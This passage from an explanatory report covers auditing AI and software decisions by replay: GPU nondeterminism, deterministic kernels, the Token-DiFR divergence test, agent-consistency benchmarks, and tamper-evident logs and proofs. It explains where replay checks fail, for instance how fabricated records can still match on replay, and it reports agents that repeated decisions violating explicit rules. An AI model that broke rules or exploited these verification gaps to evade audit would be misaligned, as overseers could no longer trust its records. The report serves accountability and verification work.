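- Attention, in which the model relates a token to the earlier ones. A long text makes this sum too slow for one core, so the kernel has to split it. Ordinary kernels first decide how many pieces would keep the GPU busy, which depends on the load. The new kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead. It always splits 1,000 earlier tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

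With these kernels, all 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt were identical.

In the article's test of a whole server, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version, about 60% longer. The often-quoted performance loss of about 20% covers only matrix multiplication, compared with Nvidia's standard library cuBLAS. Cankaya understates the loss of throughput from this work by giving it as 20%. However, Thinking Machines Lab had made little effort to optimise its kernels.

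*DeepSeek-V4*, published less than a year later, reports much better results. DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for both training and use of its models "with minimal performance overhead", and calls the overhead negligible when the model is generating text. For attention, one kernel handles each text on a single group of the GPU's processing units. When too few texts remain to fill the GPU, a second kernel spreads a text over several groups, but adds the numbers in the same order as the first. For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library, which it says matches or beats the usual method of splitting sums in most major cases. DeepSeek's discussion of these kernels gives no percentage to compare with the 20%, but Alves and colleagues report that their deterministic kernels reach 95–98% of the speed of cuBLAS on recent Nvidia GPUs.

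DeepSeek's kernels are part of its own system, but organisations that run open models more often use a general serving program such as vLLM or SGLang. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang built on the new kernels within weeks, and vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these modes give repeatable results in practice.

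Under a strict definition, a system is deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the sampler, run on the same model and installation, produce bit-for-bit identical scores at every position, however the server schedules the work. Besides the batch size, the schedule can differ in three ways. The server may read a long prompt in one go or in chunks. It may calculate a score while reading existing text or while writing new text. It may also reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words. The table gives the share of comparisons that matched exactly for Gemma3-4B, a small Google model. The production systems in the table use the same attention software, FlashAttention 3.

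| System | Different batches | Different chunks | Reading or writing | Stored results reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary mode | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic mode | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

The existing modes did much better on another model, Llama3.1-8B, where three of the four deterministic set-ups matched in every comparison. So a "deterministic" setting may work for one model and fail for another, and an organisation has to test the combination it uses. Qin and colleagues' test is harder than everyday use. They chose prompt lengths close to the points where the software changes its method, and counted any difference in the scores as a mismatch, even if the model would still have written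 the same word.

The column on reading and writing matters most to an auditor. A language model can read a finished text several times faster than it can write one, so Karvonen and colleagues' verifier feeds the whole recorded answer into the model and checks the score at every position at once. But the original server computed those scores while writing the answer, and on Gemma3-4B the two methods almost never agreed exactly in the production systems. An auditor who needs an exact match must either make the model write the answer again, token by token, or use a system in which both methods add numbers in the same order.

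### Logging the conditions instead

Cankaya tested a less demanding alternative: leaving the kernels as they are and recording whatever affects them. The experiments used unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, another program for running models, on rented Nvidia GPUs with no special settings for determinism. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. Cankaya ran the same model repeatedly and measured how far apart the resulting numbers were, mainly token probabilities and some of the model's internal values. In comparisons between different conditions, the model had to continue from the same words each time, so that an early difference in wording could not distort the results.

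Repeated runs agreed in every bit when they used the same batch, type of GPU, versions of all software, number format and kernels, and divided the model among GPUs in the same way. This was true for models from several developers and for different physical GPUs of the same type.

The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to whole numbers. Cankaya traced the variation to particular kernels that convert the weights back. One model, Qwen3-8B, gave the same results every time with one such kernel but varied from run to run with another, whose code contains atomic additions. Thinking Machines Lab's statement that these calculations contain no atomic additions is therefore true of typical set-ups but not all. If repeated runs under identical conditions differ, an auditor can next check the kernels for atomic additions.

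Most of the conditions that Cankaya identified stay the same for months, so the provider has to record them only once:

- the type of GPU
- the exact model weights, in the number format used
- how the provider divided the model among GPUs
- the software versions and any custom kernels

The batch size is the exception, since it can change with every token. Recording it takes one whole number per step, so a 500-token answer needs about 500 numbers, which is negligible storage. If the server reads some requests while writing answers to others in the same step, it must also log which requests were in each group and their lengths. The record should also include the seed and temperature, because Cankaya's list covers only the calculation of the scores.

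The number of requests in the batch usually affected the result, although some adjacent batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave the same numbers. Batch size stopped mattering when the model was processing input texts of more than about 4,000 tokens. The content of the other requests never had any effect, so an auditor could presumably fill the batch with arbitrary text of the right length. This would avoid the difficulty in the Houston case, where nobody could recalculate one teacher's score without everyone else's data.

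Qin and colleagues' results suggest that a busy server needs to log more than the items on Cankaya's list. In their tests, the scores also changed with chunk sizes and the reuse of stored results, both of which vary while the server runs. Cankaya held such conditions steady, while Qin and colleagues varied them on purpose, so the two studies don't conflict. A provider that logged only the batch size could find that some replays don't match exactly.

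An auditor may be able to check a decision even when the original type of GPU is no longer available. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. For a small model, Qwen3-4B, it reproduced every value in the tested parts of the model on four types of GPU when they used an open library of kernels. With Nvidia's own library, the only mismatch was for a 100-token prompt on an H100, where about 38% of the values in one step differed because the GPU used a proprietary kernel whose order of addition Cankaya had not worked out. Applying the method to the largest models would take much more work.

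### What determinism costs and what it does not buy

The most visible drawback of making a model's output deterministic is lost speed, though the slowdown has shrunk since 2025. Qin and colleagues' system, Vosti, generates text between 1.36 and 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but is still slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. Guaranteeing determinism also took a lot of work, with about 14,000 lines of code for the main program and about 65,000 for the mathematical proof that it is deterministic. The proof covers a single GPU and does not extend to other hardware or compiler versions.

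Freezing a system so that replays give the same result can also make it less secure. A lender that pins every library must either go without security fixes or keep an old copy of the whole system for audits. Keeping a copy is usually better, since it can run offline.

Making a program deterministic doesn't make its output right. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that returns zero for every score, which is deterministic but useless. In the more realistic case of the risk score with the 0.6 limit, the lender could fix the order of addition so that the program always gets 0.6000000000000001. Every replay would then match, but the program would wrongly refuse every applicant whose true total is exactly 0.6.

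Similarly, the batch-invariant kernels made the Feynman answer repeatable but no more accurate than the 80 earlier versions. If a model's scores for "approve" and "refuse" are nearly equal, a fixed order of addition gives the same application the same answer every time, but that answer depends on an arbitrary choice by whoever wrote the kernel. Variation between runs would have been useful in such a case, because it would have shown that the decision was close.

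### Closed models behind an interface

Many organisations send their requests to a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which runs the model on its own servers and does not release the weights. An outside auditor can reuse the prompt, the model name and whatever settings the provider allows, but cannot fix the weights, software, processor type or batch size, and normally cannot find out what they were.

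Some providers accept a seed, but OpenAI, Microsoft and Google Cloud don't guarantee that reusing it will reproduce an output. OpenAI says in its documentation that it makes a best effort, but that "Determinism is not guaranteed". With each answer it also returns a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when OpenAI alters the numerical set-up of its servers, which may happen a few times a year. If the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, OpenAI says the outputs "will mostly be identical". An auditor can see from a changed fingerprint that the conditions were different, but can't use it to restore the old ones. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint are the same. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* also promises only a best effort.

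Even these controls are becoming less available. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI's newer interface has no seed setting and that the older one marks it as deprecated. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells developers to leave out the temperature and two related settings, and the interface returns an error for some values. The model also determines when and how long it thinks before answering. Users can set a general level of effort but can't turn the thinking off. An auditor therefore can't run even the imperfect temperature-zero test on a decision made with this model.

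Providers can also change how a model generates text without changing its name. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, text from three models already in use, Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark as of 3 November 2026. Text watermarks commonly shift the choice of words slightly. If this one does, an auditor who repeats an October request in December could get different wording. Output can also change by mistake. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and prevented the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so that Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English prompts. Once the provider has fixed such a bug, nobody outside the company can reproduce a decision made while it was active.

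A lender that uses a closed model can save the full prompt, the reply, the exact model name, all settings and any fingerprint, and can choose a dated version of the model if the provider offers one. This is enough to replay the lender's own code around the model. To replay the model's judgement exactly, the provider would have to keep the old weights and software, log the conditions on the server, and either re-run the request itself or give an auditor access. The service Alves and colleagues describe runs open models and already returns the seed, the GPU type, the driver version and a hash of the software with each answer. Providers of closed models could record the same information without publishing their weights.

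## How a replayed result is compared with the recorded one

An auditor who replays a loan refusal only has to check that the replay also produces a refusal. A risk score, a page of text or an agent's chain of actions can differ from the record for harmless reasons, so the auditor needs a rule for how much difference still counts as a match. The auditor should choose this rule before the replay, because someone who chooses it afterwards can make it loose enough to accept almost any difference.

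| Rule | When it reports a match | Typical false alarm | Typical missed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equality | The two results are identical | Rounding changes one word in a long text | A wrong rule happens to give the same yes or no |
| Tolerance | The results differ by no more than a set amount | Harmless noise slightly exceeds the limit | A small error moves a score across a threshold |
| Statistical test | Over many results, the differences are no larger than in honest runs | An honest server has an unusual set-up | The fault affects only one decision, or very few |

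### Exact equality

Exact equality is the natural rule for a deterministic program. Karvonen and colleagues note that it is also enough for a language model if the hardware and software are the same and the kernels are batch-invariant. Otherwise, requiring exact equality produces many false alarms.

*Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Navin Kumar R, 2026) measured how often a model's answers change when it is run differently. The study gave a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, 150 arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, always took the highest-scoring token, and compared the first 128 tokens of each answer. When the model was run again the same way, none of 60 answers changed. Padding the prompts to a standard length changed 68% of the answers, and processing four prompts together changed 69%. Speculative decoding, in which the model checks several guessed tokens at once, changed 60%. An auditor who required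 identical text would therefore reject most honest answers when the replay differed from the original run in any of these ordinary ways.

Longer replayed texts are more likely to differ from the recorded ones. Speculative decoding had changed 32% of the answers by the 64th token and 60% by the 128th. After the first changed token, the model is continuing a different text, so *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) treats only the position of that token as informative. The number of different words after it is a poor measure of the size of the original error.

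Two texts can differ in wording and still give the same answer, so it makes sense to compare the decisions separately from the wording. But comparing only the decisions misses faults like the undisclosed 33% cap, which leads to the same refusal when the ratio is 37.5%. For the loan, the auditor should also check that the replayed ratio and cap exactly match the recorded ones.

### Tolerance near a threshold

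Under a tolerance rule, a replayed score *y*′ matches the recorded score *y* if |*y*′ − *y*| ≤ *ε*, where *ε* is the largest difference the auditor accepts. Suppose the lender's program refuses anyone with a risk score above 0.6, and the auditor sets *ε* at 0.01. The recorded score was 0.605, which led to a refusal, and the replay gives 0.598. The scores differ by 0.007, so they count as a match, but the replay approves the loan.

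The auditor can prevent this by also requiring the decisions to match exactly. The auditor also needs to flag any recorded score between 0.59 and 0.61, even if the decisions agree, because the tolerance allows either decision in that range.

A tolerance can also hide an error that always goes in the same direction. If a fault in the lender's program adds 0.008 to every score, each replay on a correct copy will be within 0.01 of the recorded score. But the lender will wrongly refuse every applicant whose true score is above 0.592 and no higher than 0.6. An auditor could find the fault by averaging the signed differences over many cases. Rounding errors usually average close to zero, whereas this fault would produce an average difference of 0.008.

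To choose *ε*, the auditor can measure how much honest runs vary. Khan and Navin Kumar R used 42 prompts to measure how far noise raised a competing token's score relative to the leading token's. The shift was at most 0.375 at 99% of positions. On other prompts, the noise exceeded this bound at 99 of 17,178 positions. The leading token changed 309 times, but never where its lead was above the bound. An auditor can apply the same reasoning to a decision. If "refuse" leads "approve" by more than noise can shift them, a mismatch needs another explanation. The 0.375 bound comes from one small model on one GPU, so each system needs its own measurement.

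### A statistical test: Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues' method, published in November 2025, scores each divergence by its size. Its name, Token-DiFR, is short for "token divergence from reference". It works as follows:

1. The provider generates an answer with a known seed and known settings, and the auditor receives the tokens.
2. The auditor feeds the prompt and the recorded answer into a trusted copy of the model, which calculates its scores at each position from the recorded text before it.
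3. The auditor uses the seed to regenerate the random numbers and adds them to the scores, as in the sampling formula in the previous section. The token with the highest total, *z*, is the one the trusted copy would have chosen.
4. The divergence is *δ* = *z*(trusted copy's token) − *z*(recorded token). It is zero if the tokens are the same. The auditor caps very large values so that a few of them don't dominate the result.
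5. The auditor averages *δ* over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

For example, suppose the trusted copy's totals are 7.31 for "refuse" and 7.29 for "approve". A recorded "approve" then has a divergence of 0.02, which rounding could easily cause. If the total for "approve" were 4.10, the divergence would be 3.21, which rounding would be much less likely to explain. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that individual tokens rarely change when the preceding text is the same, and *MarginGate* (2026) reports that changes caused by batching are mostly swaps between the leading candidates. A recorded token that the trusted copy ranks low is therefore suspicious.

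The main test was whether Token-DiFR could detect 4-bit quantization. Quantization means storing a model's weights less precisely to save memory and computation. The reference model used 16 bits per weight, while 4 bits allow a stored number to take only 16 different values. A provider that quantizes a model without saying so is not running the model it advertised.

Karvonen and colleagues measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from the faulty set-up scores higher than one from an honest set-up. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUC was 0.53 for batches of one token, 0.978 for 100 and 0.9993 for 300. One token is not enough because the 4-bit version chose the same token as the trusted copy 93% of the time, not much less than the 97% for honest runs on a different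 type of GPU.

An AUC above 0.999 covers all possible thresholds, including some that would falsely flag many honest providers. If only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms count, the AUC at 300 tokens falls to 0.977, and it takes 1,000 tokens to reach 1.000. The stricter figure is more useful for an audit, because even a 1% rate would produce about 100 false alarms in 10,000 checks of honest output.

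Smaller faults were harder to find. When the honest runs came from several GPU set-ups, the test could not detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 at the 1% limit, even with 10,000 tokens. When the provider and the auditor had the same set-up, a few thousand tokens were enough. The average also missed a bug that made the model choose at random between its two most likely tokens 1% of the time, but a version of the test that counts only the largest divergences caught it with 10,000 tokens. An auditor should therefore run several versions, since each is sensitive to different faults.

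The auditor also has to decide which runs count as honest. Qwen3-30B-A3B had an average divergence of 0.06 when it ran on Hugging Face's software with no deliberate fault, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit version on vLLM. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of the honest baseline for their main results, and they say the user can decide whether to accept such differences. Including those runs would probably have made quantization much harder to detect from average divergence.

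Token-DiFR evaluates a batch of output as a whole, so it provides little evidence about a one-word refusal. For short outputs, Karvonen and colleagues propose Activation-DiFR, in which the provider also stores a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values. This method detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, but it does not check how those tokens were selected. Both methods require the model's weights, so an outside auditor cannot use them on a closed model.

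### Whether leftover randomness rules out an audit

Kumar takes a stricter view in *Why Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence Cannot Be Audit Grade*, arguing that an audit by replay requires "record-determinism", meaning that the preserved record allows only one outcome. A system fails this requirement if it could either approve or refuse given the same record. The requirement allows randomness only if the record captures all of it.

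This argument is strong when one person disputes one decision. If the same record can lead to an approval on one run and a refusal on another, neither result shows whether the lender followed its procedure. A statistical test of the provider's output doesn't settle that person's case either, and Kumar treats such tests as a different kind of audit.

However, the requirement excludes fewer AI systems than the title suggests. Cankaya's experiments showed that many language models produce exactly the same output again if the record includes the batch size and other conditions. A record can also be enough to reproduce the decision even if it isn't enough to reproduce every number behind it. For example, if noise can shift the score for "approve" relative to "refuse" by at most 0.4, and "refuse" leads by 3, every run will refuse even though the scores may vary.

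This comparison works best when the model gives its decision straight away. In Khan and Navin Kumar R's tests, the two leading tokens were within 0.375 of each other at 10.9% of positions. At that rate, a model that reasons for 128 tokens before deciding would pass through about 14 such positions, and a different choice at any of them could change its reasoning. The auditor can hold the recorded reasoning fixed, as Token-DiFR does, and check each choice in turn. This can show that each recorded choice was consistent with the model, but not that the model would reach the same decision again. Kumar is right on this point, and the auditor should report that the record does not determine the decision.

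With hosted models, an auditor often has to accept less than an exact match. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which describes a tool for finding the causes of agents' failures, reports the share of actions that match and does not claim that the agent is reproducible. It notes that a local model replays exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed.

### Levels of comparison for agents

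An agent produces a chain of tool calls as well as a decision. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian distinguishes five levels at which to compare two runs. The examples here are for an agent that handles loan applications.

| Level | Example of a difference it reveals |
|---|---|
| Decision | One run approves and the other refuses |
| Set of tools | Only one run checks the applicant's employer |
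| Order of tools | One run requests the credit file twice |
| Tools and arguments | One run requests another person's credit file |
| Tools, arguments and results | The same request returns different debts |

If two runs match on the arguments passed to each tool, they also match on the order and the set of tools called. A match on the decision does not fit into this ranking, because an agent can call the same tools in the same order and still decide differently.

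Khatchadourian's study, first published in January 2026, covers 2,957 runs of agents on two tasks with 50 invented cases each. The agents decided how to handle alerts about suspicious transactions in one task and errors in financial data in the other. Models running locally handled each case eight times, and models accessed through an API handled it three times. On the data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but it used the same set of tools for 56% and the same tools in the same order for 26%. On the transaction alerts, the open model GPT-OSS 20B was more consistent in its tools than in its decisions, repeating its order of tools in 92% of cases and its decision in 86%.

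In one case, a trade had a negative price. Sonnet 4 decided to quarantine the record in every run, but it called the tool for alerting a person only in the first. An auditor who compared only the decisions would have missed this difference.

The 84% probably makes Sonnet 4's judgement look more stable than it was. Khatchadourian reports in *DFAH-Bench* that Sonnet 4's most common decision was "quarantine" in 49 of the 50 cases, and a model that gives almost every case the same label will often repeat that label when a case is replayed. The test software also entered "quarantine" whenever it could not find a valid decision in the model's answer, and the logs don't show how often that happened.

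*DFAH-Bench* includes a newer experiment that fixes this problem and also records arguments and results. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each worked three times through 100 synthetic cases, half transaction alerts and half data errors. Ten of the 600 runs lacked a valid record, each from a different set of three runs by one model on one case. Khatchadourian excluded those ten sets, which left 570 runs. Sonnet 5 had 44 data-error cases left, one below the planned minimum. The table shows the average share of runs that gave the most common result for their case.

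| Level | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs, this share cannot fall below 33%, because when all three results differ, one of them still counts as the most common. The figures in the last row are quite close to that minimum. They are also not comparable with the January figures, which count only cases where all runs agreed. If exactly two of the three runs agreed in every case, the July measure would give 67% and the January measure 0%.

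Some differences in the last row matter more than others. In one case, Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and decided to escalate each time. In the first run, the phrase it used to search for earlier fixes found nothing, but its phrase in the other two runs found an entry covering 50 earlier cases. It also worded its reason for escalating differently each time. An exact-equality check counts the different wording and the failed search as the same kind of mismatch, although only the search changed the evidence the agent saw.

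*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) provides some evidence on which level to check first. Six models performed 19 simulated office tasks ten times each (1,140 runs). On a scale from 0 to 1, with partial credit, consistency was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for their arguments. The final texts matched exactly less than 5% of the time. Agents completed 90% of tasks correctly where the order of tools was more consistent, compared with 61% where it was less consistent. Consistency in the arguments did not predict success. This suggests checking the order of tools first, but the arguments still need checking because, although a reworded email is usually harmless, a changed argument can also request the wrong person's credit file.

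The order of calls can also vary harmlessly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and found that agents were much more consistent from run to run in the types of action they took than in the order they took them. For the loan agent, a sensible rule would require the same decision and the same mandatory checks, with the same names and amounts in those checks. It could allow independent lookups to run in a different order and free text to vary.

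A strict rule is still realistic for an agent with a fixed routine. In another *DFAH-Bench* experiment, two local models had to consult the same four sources in every case and compare the figures. In 99 of 100 groups of eight runs, all eight runs had identical decisions, arguments and results. Formatting errors made the remaining group unusable.

### The number of repeats

Agreement depends on how often someone runs the agent. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that returns one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, independently each time. The probability that all *k* runs agree is

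*P*(all agree) = 0.9*ᵏ* + 0.1*ᵏ*

which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. The agent is the same in both cases, but eight runs provide more chances to see the rarer answer. The January study used eight runs for local models and three for the others, so its percentages cannot rank the two groups. The average share of runs giving the most common answer is much less affected, at 91% for three runs and 90% for eight.

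With these probabilities, the original run and a single replay agree 82% of the time, so an honest lender would produce a mismatch in about 18% of replays. If the first replay disagrees, the auditor can run more and see whether the recorded answer ever appears. An answer with a probability of 0.1 would fail to appear in 29 replays only about 5% of the time. If that happens, the auditor has good reason to think that the recorded answer had a probability below 0.1, or that the conditions have changed.

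More repeats cannot correct a bad log or a bad decision. In other *DFAH-Bench* tests, agreement stayed perfect even after the same calls were deleted from every log, and models sometimes repeated decisions that broke an explicit rule.

### Investigating a mismatch

An auditor who finds a mismatch should save a copy of the record and repeat the replay under identical conditions. If the replays differ from each other, something in the set-up is still varying. If they match, the auditor can look for the first intermediate value that differs from the record and check possible causes, starting with the most ordinary.

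The first thing to look for is a missing input, most likely a clock reading, an exchange rate, an earlier decision held in memory or the reply to a request that the program sent live. For the applicant paid in euros, the ratio differed although the income and debts were the same, which suggests that the missing input was the exchange rate.

The next thing to check is the version, including settings and any text the software adds to a prompt. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, and three diverged clearly from the reference. Two of those three used an older template for formatting conversations, with an older set of standing instructions. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains much of the divergence, so a high divergence score did not prove that the model was worse. If an older version reproduces the recorded results, the lender may simply have logged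 the wrong version number.

Numerical variation is a plausible cause of a mismatch only if the replayed and recorded results are close. The auditor can compare the gap with the variation between honest runs and repeat the calculation on the original type of GPU. Rounding can explain a score of 0.6000000000000001 where the record has 0.6, but not a ratio of 35% where the record has 37.5%. Mismatches that mostly favour the lender also need another explanation, unless the program's order of addition shifts the same totals in the same direction every time.

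If none of this explains the mismatch, the remaining possibilities are an altered record and an undisclosed procedure. A hidden rule tends to leave a pattern. With the secret cap of 33%, every mismatch would be a refusal of someone whose ratio lies between the secret cap and the official one. If all the mismatches were in one loan officer's cases, that officer may have been overriding the program. A single altered record may leave no pattern, so the auditor would have to compare it with a copy that the lender does not control, such as the credit bureau's.

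## How to know that the record and the program are the original ones

A lender that controls its own log can write in whatever debts would justify a refusal, run version 2.3 on them, and store the output. A replay will then match the stored output, even though the debts are false. An auditor can catch a false debt figure by checking the credit bureau's copy, but outsiders rarely hold a copy of the rest of the record.

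In *Accountable Virtual Machines*, Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues (2010) say that replay by itself is not enough to check software that runs on someone else's computer. That computer could record false information that replays correctly, or show different logs to different auditors.

### When a match is no evidence

The weight of a match depends on a likelihood ratio, which compares how often honest and fabricated records match:

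odds of honesty after a match = odds before × *P*(match | honest) / *P*(match | fabricated)

Suppose the auditor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the records are honest. If the program is deterministic, honest records always match, and so do records the lender fabricated by running the program. A match is equally likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1, even after 10,000 matches.

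Replay catches careless fabrication. If a lender made up its records by hand and had a 5% chance of getting each output wrong, the probability that 100 records would all match on replay is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If all 100 did match, the odds that the records were genuine rather than made up by hand would therefore increase by a factor of about 170.

If the procedure is random, a match can be slight evidence that the record was forged. The agent in the previous section gave its usual answer 90% of the time, so an honest record matches a single replay 82% of the time. A forger who always stores the usual answer gets a match 90% of the time. A match is therefore about 0.91 times as likely with an honest record as with a forged one (0.82 / 0.90).

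Some checks on language models use fingerprints of the model's internal values, and they have the same limit. A provider could write any text and compute matching fingerprints afterwards. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that such fingerprints can show that a text is consistent with a model but not that the model produced it.

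To learn more from a match, the auditor needs an additional check that fabricated records tend to fail. There are five main candidates.

| Method | What it can show | What the auditor has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Nobody has changed the entries before a known hash | The hash function and the copy of that hash | Negligible |
| Outside timestamp | The record existed by a certain date | The publisher's date | One short published value per batch |
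| Commitment to the program | The lender fixed the program before the decisions | The date of the commitment | Small, but every update needs a new one |
| Attestation by secure hardware | A particular program ran | The maker of the processor | Special hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A fixed program turns fixed inputs into a fixed output | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | Very high for language models |

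### Hash chains and outside timestamps

Haeberlen and colleagues calculate each hash in the chain from the previous one, *hᵢ₋₁*, and the new entry:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *sᵢ* ‖ *tᵢ* ‖ *H*(*cᵢ*)), starting from *h₀* = 0

where *H* is the hash function, *sᵢ* is the entry's sequence number, *tᵢ* is its type, *cᵢ* is its content, and ‖ means joining the items together.

In a simplified version that can be worked out by hand, each hash is the last three digits of the sum of 31 times the previous hash, the sequence number, and the applicant's debts. The last column shows the hashes after the lender changes the second applicant's debts from 1,000 to 1,500 and recalculates the chain.

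| Entry | Debts | Calculation | Hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 31 × 0 + 1 + 900 = 901 | 901 | 901 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 31 × 901 + 2 + 1,000 = 28,933 | 933 | 433 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 31 × 933 + 3 + 1,200 = 30,126 | 126 | 626 |

If the lender changes only the debts, the second entry no longer matches its hash of 933. If it replaces that hash with 433, the third entry no longer matches its own hash. If it recalculates both hashes, the chain is consistent again, and only someone who kept the old final hash of 126 can tell that anything changed. With this simplified function, debts of 2,000 would also give the second entry the same hash as debts of 1,000, but finding such a substitute is practically impossible with real hash functions.

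A hash chain protects the record only if someone outside the lender holds a hash from it. The lender could publish the latest hash every evening. Kroll and colleagues suggest using a newspaper or the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, because both have a reliable publication date. Each hash is short and covers all earlier entries, so publishing it costs about the same however many decisions the lender records.

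If a lender publishes a hash of its decision log every evening, it can't secretly rewrite a refusal months later, when the applicant disputes it. But it can still add invented debts to the record of a 10:14 decision until that evening's hash is published. Publishing hashes more often shortens this period, although a loan officer could still enter a false figure at the moment of decision. The lender could also keep two logs, publish a hash of each, and show the auditor the more convenient one, so the auditor should insist on a single published series of hashes.

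### Committing to the program in advance

A lender can also fabricate the program by waiting until the decisions are made and then writing a program that reproduces them all. To rule this out, it can publish a commitment to the program before it receives any applications. Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the program from the commitment, and the lender cannot later swap in a different program.

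One way to make a commitment is to hash the program together with a long random number, the opening key. Without the key, a competitor who knew the general form of the debt rule could find the cap by hashing versions with 33%, 34% and so on until one matched. To open the commitment, the lender gives the auditor the program and the key, and the auditor recalculates the hash.

A lender might refuse to open its commitment, or might have committed to a meaningless file. In either case, Kroll and colleagues note, an outsider could tell that the lender had misbehaved, but not how. They suggest that an oversight authority could assume the missing file would have counted against the lender, as US courts may do when a party deliberately fails to preserve electronic evidence.

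Even a properly opened commitment doesn't show that the lender used the committed program. Kroll and colleagues point out that many US jurisdictions require certified voting software, but officials have often run updated, uncertified versions to fix bugs or add functions. A commitment to the certified version would have remained valid while officials ran a different one.

### Attestation by secure hardware

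Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside. The processor calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a key traceable to the manufacturer. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets an outsider check which program the processor loaded.

In the service that Alves and colleagues describe, the operator signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output, and may add an attestation. If someone formally disputes the result, verifiers re-run the request in trusted execution environments, which let them use the customer's encrypted data without exposing it. They then vote on whether the output is identical. If fewer than two thirds of the votes confirm this, the operator loses money it had deposited. Because these re-runs happen only in disputes, Alves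 and colleagues put the normal running cost close to that of ordinary use.

They also list the conditions the service depends on: the hardware protection holds, the encrypted records remain available, and verifiers with at least two thirds of the deposited money are honest. An auditor who accepts the result relies on all of these as well as on the replay.

Attestation covers the program but not its inputs. If the lender enters false debts, the processor will attest to a correct calculation from them. The lender could also run the attested program several times with different inputs and keep only the result it prefers, unless the system counts the runs.

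### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Kroll and colleagues combine such proofs with separate commitments to the decision procedure, the inputs and the output. The proof shows that running the committed procedure on the committed inputs gives the committed output. Anyone can check this without seeing the lender's rule or the applicant's finances. If the lender uses the same commitment to the procedure for every applicant, outsiders can also see that it applied the same rule to all of them.

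Such a proof amounts to a replay that people can check without access to the data, so, like other replays, it can't show that the inputs are true. A lender that commits to false debts can produce a valid proof that its program refuses the loan. The proof is stronger evidence if someone other than the lender has committed to the inputs, for example if the credit bureau signed the file before the lender received it.

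Proofs for language models still take too long to be practical. Rinberg and colleagues report that proofs for models on the scale of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. At 200 seconds per token, proving a 500-token answer would take about 28 hours. Alves and colleagues put the time to prove one full pass through a large model at minutes to hours, even with specialised hardware. Proving the result of a rule that does one division is far more realistic.

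*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs for government records when even the rules are secret. The design prevents officials from back-dating records and holds them accountable for deletions. A similar design could suit a lender, which data protection law may require to erase personal data but which should not be able to erase inconvenient decisions unnoticed.

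### The visa lottery that failed

Kroll and colleagues show how these tools could work together in the Diversity Visa Lottery, which the US State Department runs each year for people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. The law provides about 50,000 visas, but the department selects about 100,000 winners because many don't qualify or don't complete their applications. For the 2012 visas, there were 14,768,658 qualified entries, according to the State Department's *DV 2012 Selected Entrants*.

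The first draw for these visas, in 2011, went wrong. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2011), the computer was supposed to number the entries, put them in random order and take winners from the top of the list. A new program instead took winners in the original numerical order, which roughly followed the order of arrival. As a result, 98% of the winners had applied in the first two days of the 30-day entry period.

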